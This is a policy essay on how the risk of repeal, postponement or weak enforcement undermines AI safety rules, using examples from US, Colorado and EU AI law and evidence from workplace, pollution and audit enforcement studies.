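Finding and punishing a violation can take years, and the rule has to last that long for the penalty to matter. In the expected-penalty formula, k is the chance that the rule lasts long enough. A developer planning a safety programme has to guess how elections, lawsuits and trade disputes will affect k over several years.

### What a risk of repeal costs

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety programme costs 40 now and spares the developer an expected penalty of 15 in each of the next four years, provided the rule is still in force. If nobody can repeal the rule, the programme saves 60 and is clearly worth its cost. If there is a 25 percent chance of repeal each year, the rule has a 75 percent chance of lasting through the first year, a 56 percent chance of lasting through the second, and so on. The expected saving is then

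15 × (0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴) ≈ 31

This saving is less than the programme's cost of 40, so the developer does better to skip the programme. If the yearly chance of repeal is 5 percent, the saving is about 53 and the programme pays for itself. The developer breaks even when the yearly chance is about 16 percent. The inspectors, the courts and the fine are the same in every case, so the difference comes only from the chance of repeal.

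Whether compliance is worthwhile depends heavily on when the developer has to spend the money. If the programme instead cost 10 a year and the developer could cancel it at any time, it would be worth running for as long as the rule stood, whatever the chance of repeal. An unstable rule can therefore still get companies to file incident reports, but it is much less likely to get them to rebuild a data centre so that nobody can steal a model's weights.

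### Why a government may not keep its word

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them. They build, and the government pays for the dams.

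A safety rule for AI could fail because the government becomes less willing to enforce it. For example, a government might announce that it will block the release of any model that fails a safety test. Two years later, a popular developer's new model fails while thousands of businesses are waiting for it and a foreign rival is about to release something similar. Blocking the model now has far greater drawbacks than the government expected when it announced the rule. A developer that expects the government to give way has less reason to prepare for the test, even if the government originally intended to enforce the rule.

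Kydland and Prescott concluded that policy should follow rules that are hard to change quickly. They suggested that new rules for economic policy take effect only after a two-year delay. In the example above, a two-year delay before any repeal took effect would raise the expected saving from 31 to about 50, because only the penalties in the third and fourth years would be at risk. The programme would pay for itself even though repeal was just as likely. But a legislature that can repeal a rule can usually repeal the waiting period too.

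### Promises that investors believed

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England solved a similar problem after its revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had sometimes refused to repay their loans on the agreed terms, which made lenders wary. After the revolution the Crown could no longer change the terms without Parliament, where lenders had plenty of influence. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and interest rates eventually fell. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, so a new veto may not make a government's promises believable straight away.

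In 1994 Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines. A telephone company can't move its cables once it has laid them, so a government is tempted to promise it good prices before it builds and hold them down afterwards. They found that the kind of rule that reassures investors depends on a country's other institutions. Chile wrote detailed pricing rules into a statute, which its separation of powers made hard to amend. A British statute offers less reassurance because a government with a majority can rewrite it. Britain instead put price limits in the company's licence, which the regulator could change only with the company's consent or after an inquiry by a separate competition body.

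Lenders and telephone companies could withhold money or go to court if a government broke its promise to them. With a safety rule, the government promises to punish a company that breaks it, and the company gains if the government relents. The people who lose protection are scattered, often don't know they have lost it, and hold no licence that they could enforce in court. A developer that has already paid for its safety programme comes closest to having an investor's stake in the rule, since repeal would help rivals that hadn't paid for one.

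### Vetoes

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains the stability of laws by whose consent is needed to change them. Adding a person or party with a veto can shrink the set of changes that everyone accepts but cannot enlarge it. The set shrinks very little if the newcomer agrees with the others about nearly everything, so stability depends on how far apart the veto holders' views are as well as how many veto holders there are.

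In 1999, Tsebelis studied laws on working time and working conditions in fifteen western European countries. Governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer major laws. Governments that differed sharply from their predecessors passed more, which suggests that rules are most at risk just after a large change of power.

Vetoes protect outdated rules as well as good ones, and they block new rules. A developer in a country with many vetoes and no AI law can be somewhat confident that it will have no duties.

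### Five rules and what happened to them

| Rule | Made | Changed | Who changed it | Route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order 14110 on AI | October 2023 | January 2025 | President Trump | Another executive order |
| Colorado's AI Act | May 2024 | Delayed August 2025, replaced May 2026 | Legislature and governor | New statutes |
| EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems | June 2024 | Postponed July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Amending regulation |
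| GDPR | April 2016 | Main duties still in force | – | Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 |
| Protection of US Federal Trade Commissioners from dismissal | 1914 | June 2026 | Supreme Court | Constitutional ruling |

These cases are well known partly because people fought over them, so they can't show how often governments drop safety rules. They are more useful for comparing how hard different kinds of rule are to remove.

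Executive Order 14110 was the easiest to undo, because a president could revoke it alone. It required developers to report to the federal government on training runs above 10^26 operations and on the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after President Biden issued it, in a document that also cancelled dozens of other Biden orders. The Commerce Department had proposed a regular reporting schedule in 2024 but hadn't finalized it. The three state laws on frontier developers still use the order's compute threshold.

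The GDPR has been much harder to change. It took more than four years to pass, during which members of the European Parliament proposed over 3,000 amendments. It can be weakened only if the Commission proposes a change and both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree to it. Companies that built privacy programmes in 2018 have therefore been able to use them for many years.

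The GDPR's practical meaning has been less stable than its text. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the arrangement under which many companies sent data to the United States, and the European Commission didn't approve a replacement until July 2023. During those three years, companies were much less certain about what the same law allowed.

### How Colorado's law failed before it started

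Colorado's AI Act covered discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It placed no duties on developers about catastrophic risk, but it shows how a rule can be repealed before anyone has to follow it. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 and soon joined the AI industry in worrying that it went too far, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that legislators failed to agree on changes at a special session in August 2025, so they moved the start date from February to June 2026.

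On 9 April 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law. It argued, among other things, that preventing "algorithmic discrimination" would force it to make Grok express the state's idea of fairness. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Tech Times, the federal government had never before tried to strike down a state AI law.

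Colorado's attorney general and xAI had jointly asked the federal court for the order of 27 April, as Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's request to suspend it. The court made no finding on whether the law was constitutional, and some headlines were misleading in saying that it had blocked the law.

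Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Senate had passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuits probably explain why legislators hurried more than why they rewrote the law, because a working group convened by Polis had already spent months on a new framework. The need for approval from both chambers and the governor gave the existing law little protection, because Democrats controlled all three and Polis already had doubts about the law.

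The duties in Colorado's replacement law begin in January 2027, but enforcement could start later because the agreement with xAI covers this law too. Colorado adopted final rules in November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask the court to suspend the law, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If xAI does so, the attorney general has to wait for the ruling before enforcing it. Until 2030, he must also give companies 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing.

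The attorney general tried to reassure businesses by saying he would focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement isn't binding and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber had an interest in arguing this because it wanted at least twelve more months. But the objection is sound, and would apply equally to a promise of strict enforcement.

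### Europe's postponement

The EU AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which enacted the delay, came into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date. Most stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028.

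The official reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. A company can't easily prove that a system is accurate enough if no one has settled how to measure accuracy. *Η ΕΕ συμφώνησε σε απλούστερους κανόνες για το AI Act* (InfoCom, 2026) reports the Parliament's explanation that the standards and support should exist before the duties apply. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) adds that industry and member states doubted whether companies and regulators would be ready. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the original deadline practically impossible to meet, according to *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* (The Decoder).

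A postponement can still weaken incentives as much as a serious risk of repeal. In the earlier example, delaying a rule by 16 months would cut the saving from 60 to 40, which is what the programme costs, even if the rule was otherwise certain to survive. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they had to, and next time some may wait. If enough wait, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay, much as the houses on the flood plain became an argument for dams. Legislators reduced this danger a little by setting fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were completed.

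The amendment also made parts of the law stricter. Negotiators restored a duty to register systems that providers consider exempt, and they halved a proposed six-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. They also added the ban on AI tools that undress people. The duties on general-purpose models weren't delayed, and the AI Office gained its powers over frontier developers on the planned date.

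Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the EU's changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU delayed what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. If those demands are excessive, the same pressure for delay will return in 2027.

### The American fight over state laws

In the United States, the main threat to state safety laws is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the proposal. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, because even the proposal's main supporter, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed.

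President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Besides setting up the task force on state AI laws, executive order 14365 of December 2025 made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would displace laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). No court had settled the question by early December. Colorado had rewritten its law before any judge could rule, so the threat of a lawsuit can get a state to change its law even if the legal theory behind the threat is weak.

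In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have given CAISI, the federal testing body, $100 million a year and the job of overseeing compulsory audits of frontier developers. In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought it would do more harm than good as written. No existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts might apply it to far more than the three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock would have accepted a narrower trade, in which federal duties on audits, transparency and incident reports replaced only their state equivalents.

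Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

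Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within five days. If it also barred states from adding to the rule, federal law would override both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. If the federal rule were only a minimum, it would override California's deadline but not New York's, which is stricter. Comparing whole laws is harder, because one state may require faster reports and another stricter audits, and someone would have to decide which law protects people more.

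The technology industry argues that without a single standard, companies face conflicting definitions and duties, which burden small firms most. CCIA, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about productivity. The argument about small firms is also weak for frontier safety laws, because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

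The election changed the bill more than it changed the chance of a federal law. President Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, leaving them 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect one either (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The vetoes that protect California's law from Congress are therefore also likely to block a stronger national law.

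### Trump v. Slaughter

A legislature can also try to make enforcement stable by protecting the people who carry it out from dismissal. Congress gave the FTC five members with seven-year terms and let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

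In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that the president must be free to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. The ruling overturned what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC members' protection from dismissal. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep similar protection because of the bank's distinct history.

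The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of other commissions without cause as well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress therefore probably can't create an AI regulator that fines developers and also protect its commissioners from such dismissal. It might still protect the members of a body that only tests models and gives advice, because the Court left that possibility open for agencies with no executive power.

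The ruling does less practical harm at the FTC than its broad scope suggests. The Democratic chair had already resigned, as outgoing chairs usually do, so President Trump could have gained a majority by filling her seat without dismissing anyone. Dismissing members from the other party still matters, because they can read the agency's files and object in public, as two commissioners did over the 2019 Facebook settlement. Without such members, an agency can more quietly drop a case against a favoured company.

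Roberts argues that voters can hold a president responsible for what agencies do only if the president controls them. The argument has some force, since an independent commission can also protect a bad policy from voters who want to change it. But voters judge a president on many things, and few will hear that an agency closed an investigation into an AI company. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accuses the majority of unsettling more than a century of law and leaving lower courts to deal with the confusion.

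The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a supermajority for important decisions. On a commission split 3–2 between the parties, requiring four votes would give the minority party a veto and make it harder to punish anyone.

The ruling doesn't apply to state officials such as California's attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor. EU law protects some regulators much more strongly. It requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The AI Office has no such protection, because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States.

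### Telling correction from retreat

Some instability in safety rules is healthy. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma that applies well to AI. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. Governments can partly escape this dilemma by passing rules early and continuing to correct them. Fiefia criticised the proposed three-year limit on state laws for a similar reason, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

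Any government that weakens a rule can call the change a correction, and Colorado's replacement of its AI law has been described both ways. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a sponsor presents the replacement as the product of years of work to find the right policy. PYMNTS takes a similar view in its headline, *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker had called Colorado the clearest case of retrenchment in AI regulation anywhere, and in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) it found that the final text confirmed this.

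A change to a safety rule can reasonably be called a correction if the new rule would still make a company change its conduct when it causes the harm that the old rule addressed. If the new rule would not do this, the change can still be called a correction if the government learned something about the old rule that explains why, and an outsider could check it. A postponement counts as a correction only for as long as the reason for it lasts.

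| Change | Would a harmful company still have to change? | Could an outsider check the reason? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation of order 14110 | No, nothing federal replaced the reporting duty | No, the revocation cited no evidence about the reports | Retreat |
| Colorado's replacement law | Sometimes, if an affected person complains | Partly, since the constitutional doubts were real but untested | Mostly retreat |
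| EU postponement | Yes, but only from December 2027 | Yes, the standards were missing | Correction so far |
| OpenAI's proposal to extend SB 53 to models in testing | Yes, in more cases than before | Yes, the law hadn't covered the Hugging Face attack | Correction, if it passes |

Colorado is the hardest case to judge. Its new law gives people who are refused a job or a loan an explanation and, in many cases, a human review. Jones Walker thinks some of the new duties may be harder to carry out than the old ones. But the legislature dropped the old law's duties to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess a system's effects every year. A biased hiring tool could therefore stay in use until a rejected applicant challenged the result, and New York City's experience suggests that very few would. The old law never took effect, so legislators could not have learned from how it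 worked in practice.

The test doesn't measure whether a retreat is wise. Someone who thinks Colorado's original law would have done more harm than good can call the change a retreat and still welcome it. Governments that plan for revision from the start also pass the test more easily. The EU lets the Commission update the compute threshold for systemic risk without amending the AI Act, and New York lets a state department write more detailed rules. Both arrangements make technical details easy to change while leaving the basic duty as hard to repeal as any other law.

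In 2027, EU legislators will again have to choose whether to let the duties take effect or delay them. If they delay them even though the standards are ready, missing standards will no longer explain the decision. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to consider whether companies and standards bodies have learned that late standards get the duties postponed.

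## What other safety fields show about regime type

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether democracies enforce safety rules better than autocracies do. There is more evidence from factories, mines and power plants, because governments have inspected them for decades and researchers can measure injuries, deaths and pollution. The best studies show fairly clearly which methods of enforcement work. But they compare firms within one country, and nobody can assign regimes to countries at random, so researchers have to infer the effect of the regime itself.

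### Random inspections in California

Workplace inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong, and injuries tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect, which made a better comparison possible.

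The economist David Levine and his colleagues Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 that the agency could have picked but didn't, matched by industry, region and size. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee, in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, that the inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs than the control group. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

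The study counted workers' compensation claims because companies' injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often make a company keep fuller logs, so its recorded injuries may rise while its workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled after federal officials fined a few of them for poor record-keeping.

Inspections don't seem to have reduced employment. The estimated effect was a rise of 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.8, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The evidence on sales is much weaker. The interval runs from −8.4 to 8.8 percent, so an inspection could have noticeably reduced a firm's sales without the researchers detecting it.

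The firms in the sample each had a single site and about 34 employees on average. The comparison also leaves out improvements that firms made because they feared an inspection, so it may understate what inspectors achieve.

### One press release, many workplaces

Johnson then studied workplaces that inspectors hadn't visited. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of American workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA adopted a national rule that officials would send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press if an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, so researchers can compare what happened around each afterwards.

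*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that publicity about one workplace led others to comply better and have fewer injuries. Similar workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's 2020 summary of the study. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure deserves less weight than the finding that publicity affects workplaces that inspectors don't reach.

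Publicity improved workplaces only where labour unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in unions in each county and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers an argument for safer conditions, but they need bargaining power to use it. Johnson (2022) said in a talk that the effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers.

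### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

India held competitive elections all the while that the state of Gujarat was failing to enforce its pollution limits. Gujarat's High Court tried to fix this in 1996 by introducing compulsory audits. Each highly polluting plant had to hire an auditor to measure its pollution in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors could lose their certification for a false report, and they couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

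But plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them. Auditors known for leniency also found work more easily.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years at 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

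Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that didn't choose or pay it. The improvement therefore came mostly from changing the auditors' incentives and much less, if at all, from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

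Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut the most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, including closure and disconnection from the electricity supply, and it penalized plants fairly often when it had evidence. In the expected-penalty formula, the chance of a sanction after detection (s) was already reasonable, and the audits raised the chance of detection (d). Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

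The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, for example, and rechecking would do less good if auditors still needed plants to hire them again.

### Chinese readings before and after automation

Chinese cities used to measure their own air quality and had a reason to report "blue-sky days", when pollution stayed below a cut-off. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily reports from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half the cities had reported dubious levels of PM10, small particles that people can breathe in. The suspicious reports tended to come on days when they were hardest to spot.

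The central government then built a national network of about 1,500 automatic monitoring stations in 367 cities between 2013 and 2015, according to a timeline from ABFER (2026), an Asian network of finance and economics researchers. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each station became automatic. The sample covered 654 stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association.

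Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent as soon as officials switched on the monitors, and it stayed higher. The air can't have become that much dirtier in a day, so the earlier reports had probably been about a quarter too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been taking too few precautions because they didn't know how bad the air was.

Automation worked less well at power plants, where companies install and run the monitors themselves. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide (SO2) from existing coal plants. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) studied 256 plants in four provinces and found that their reported SO2 concentrations fell by an average of 13.9 log points, or about 13 percent. It then compared the readings with NASA satellite measurements,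 but only for the 35 plants that were far enough from other large plants.

| Isolated plants | New limit, in mg per cubic metre | Fall in the plants' own readings | Fall in satellite readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less polluted regions | 200 | 28% (32.5 log points) | 19% (20.8 log points) |
| Most polluted regions | 50 | 40% (51 log points) | About zero |

Satellite readings include SO2 from every source within about 35 kilometres, so they should fall by less than a plant's own readings even if the plant reports honestly. But this can't easily explain why the satellite readings didn't fall at all in the most polluted regions, where plants had to make the largest cuts and had the strongest reason to falsify their data.

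The evidence of cheating is incomplete. The 35 plants are split between two kinds of region, so each group is very small. Plants in the most polluted regions also reported exceeding the new limit about half the time in the months after the deadline, which would be odd if they were all falsifying their readings. Some plants may have falsified readings while others, especially older and smaller ones, admitted that they couldn't comply.

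In both China and Gujarat, people with an interest in low readings controlled the measurement, and suspiciously many readings fell just within a legal limit. Neither India's elections nor the Chinese government's power over local officials prevented this. In both places, reports became more accurate when those people lost control of the measurement.

### Political connections and worker deaths

A government can also know about a danger and choose not to look closely. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) collected data on listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and similar industries from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top managers had been a mayor, a vice-mayor or a more senior official. The data covered 1,332 deaths over 1,475 company-years (a company-year is one company observed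 for one year).

Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 workers each year, compared with 0.024 at unconnected ones. After allowing for other differences, the death rate at connected companies was still two to three times as high. Fisman and Wang found the same pattern within companies when a connected manager arrived or left. That rules out some explanations, such as permanent differences in how dangerous a company's work is. But a company might still hire a former mayor for the same reasons that it cuts corners on safety.

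In years without a fatal accident, the study found no public report of a major safety violation at any connected company, while the rate at comparable unconnected companies was just under 5 percent. In years with a fatal accident, the two groups had the same rate. Connections therefore seem to protect a company from inspection before an accident, but not from the consequences afterwards. After a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices fell by up to 9 percent relative to unconnected companies' within 30 trading days, and the connected managers often left.

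China tried to change officials' incentives with quotas. Since 2004 the central government has given each province a "death ceiling" for accidents, which the province divides among its cities. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had also adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which officials who missed their safety target couldn't be promoted. After provinces adopted these rules, worker death rates fell, mostly at politically connected companies. Fisman and Wang treat this result as suggestive because provinces chose whether to adopt the rules. Pollution fines at connected companies fell too, perhaps because the companies used their influence to escape environmental rules instead of safety rules.

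The same two economists studied the ceilings in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). Reported deaths clustered just below the ceiling, which suggests that officials manipulated some of the figures. But accidental deaths also fell more in provinces that gave city officials safety incentives. The ceilings probably saved some lives and also led officials to hide some deaths, and it is hard to tell from official figures how much of each happened.

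### What comparisons between countries can show

Cross-national studies are a more direct test of whether democracy matters, and several have found that it does. The economist Matthew Kahn compared deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. He found fewer deaths in democracies and in richer countries, although richer countries had just as many disasters as poorer ones. In 2009, Thomas Bernauer and Vally Koubi used data from 42 countries between 1971 and 1996 and found that more democratic countries had less sulfur dioxide in their cities' air.

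The main weakness of such studies is that rich, capable states are also more often democratic. In an invented example, 40 of 50 capable states are democracies, but only 10 of 50 weak ones are. Accidents kill 2 people per 100,000 in every capable state and 10 in every weak one, whatever the regime. Democracies then average 3.6 deaths per 100,000 and autocracies 8.4, even though democracy itself prevented no deaths.

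Researchers try to deal with this by comparing countries with similar incomes and institutions, but that can hide a real benefit of democracy. If elections make officials less corrupt, and less corruption makes factories safer, then comparing equally corrupt countries leaves out part of what elections achieved. Shukla's *Regime Type, Property Rights, & International Trade in Developing Countries* has this problem. Among the 47 developing countries it covers, those with better government and better contract enforcement traded more, while those with freer elections traded less after Shukla controlled for government quality. The study is very weak evidence about safety because it concerns trade and has a small sample, but it illustrates how elections can look harmful when a researcher attributes their possible benefits to another variable.

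Differences in how honestly countries report deaths also bias comparisons between them. In Fisman and Wang's data on Chinese companies, the share reporting at least one workplace death rose eightfold between 2007 and 2008, when stricter disclosure rules took effect. Taken at face value, those figures would mean that workplaces had suddenly become far more dangerous. Countries that conceal deaths look safer than they are in studies that rely on official figures, so if autocracies conceal more, these studies understate the advantage of democracies. Satellite measurements avoid this bias but can't be used to count industrial accidents.

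Democracy may also help only if the government is competent. The political scientist Marina Povitkina studied carbon dioxide emissions in 144 countries from 1970 to 2011 and found that more democratic countries emitted less only when corruption was low. Emissions depend on much more than enforcement, but the result is consistent with what happened in Gujarat, where elections and a strict-looking law achieved little while auditors sold false reports.

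### Autocracies that follow rules

If competent government matters more than elections, some autocracies should enforce rules well. Dolan identifies ten capable autocracies, including Singapore and Qatar, and calls them institutional autocracies. They mostly follow their own rules on matters such as corruption and contracts, although all ten score below the world average on human rights. By contrast, 26 democracies, including Kenya and Nigeria, score below average on both capacity and rule compliance.

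Dolan finds that among autocracies, rule compliance is strongly related to state capacity but not significantly related to the quality of elections. Among democracies, state capacity and election quality matter about equally. A dictator who wants a capable state therefore gains little from holding slightly freer elections and more from letting courts enforce contracts.

Rule-following autocracies are exceptions, however. By Dolan's figures, about two in three democracies (58 of 88) have above-average rule compliance, compared with about one in seven autocracies (11 of 78). These figures depend partly on how he classifies borderline countries such as Malaysia, which he counts as an autocracy. He also measures state capacity rather than safety, so the figures don't show that Singapore's factories are safer than Brazil's.

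Despite its capacity, China doesn't belong to the rule-following group. Dolan finds that its rule compliance is below average and has declined under Xi Jinping. Fisman and Wang's company data provide an example. The government imposed ceilings on deaths in every province but was unable or unwilling to make inspectors visit a former mayor's company.

### What a press, courts and elections add

Much of what worked in these studies does not require democracy. California's random inspections require inspectors and a list of workplaces, and Gujarat's reformed audits require a central fund and engineers to repeat the readings. China's automatic monitors require money and a central government that wants accurate data from its cities. An autocracy with enough state capacity can meet all of these requirements, and China met those for automatic monitoring.

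An autocracy would find it harder to copy the effect of OSHA's press releases, which depended on newspapers that could embarrass a local employer and unions that could make demands. Autocracies can publicise violations too. China required more than 14,000 firms to publish hourly pollution readings, which let Karplus and colleagues check them. But officials who control what is published can stop publication when the readings make them look bad. Chinese law doesn't allow unions independent of the Communist Party, so workers have less power to act on what they read.

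Courts have a mixed record. Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme when the regulator was failing, and later refused industry's request to abolish the scheme. An independent court can therefore force a reluctant government to start checking and keep it from stopping. But it is much easier for a judge to order an audit than to make sure the auditor takes the readings, and the scheme had produced unreliable reports for years by the time researchers tested it.

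None of the experiments tested the effect of elections. In principle, voters can remove a politician who protects a dangerous company, while Chinese officials answer to superiors who may value growth more than safety. But voters notice explosions more readily than false pollution readings, so elections probably do more to punish visible disasters than to prevent hidden violations. China's "no safety, no promotion" rules give officials a similar incentive with a similar weakness, because superiors also judge by the deaths they hear about.

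The evidence suggests that state capacity and well-designed incentives matter more than elections for routine enforcement. A free press and independent courts probably matter most when the government itself doesn't want to know about a violation.

### From factories to a few AI developers

The Gujarat result applies best to AI, because it concerns a conflict of interest that has little to do with pollution. Illinois's law forbids tying auditors' pay to the result of an AI audit. But if developers choose their own auditors, an auditor still has a reason to be lenient, because it may want to be hired again. A state could instead assign the auditors itself and collect fees from developers to pay them.

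Random assignment would be harder to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, most of which could do much the same work. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some already have agreements with the companies. A regulator might therefore gain more from paying evaluators centrally and repeating tests than from choosing at random among three or four evaluators.

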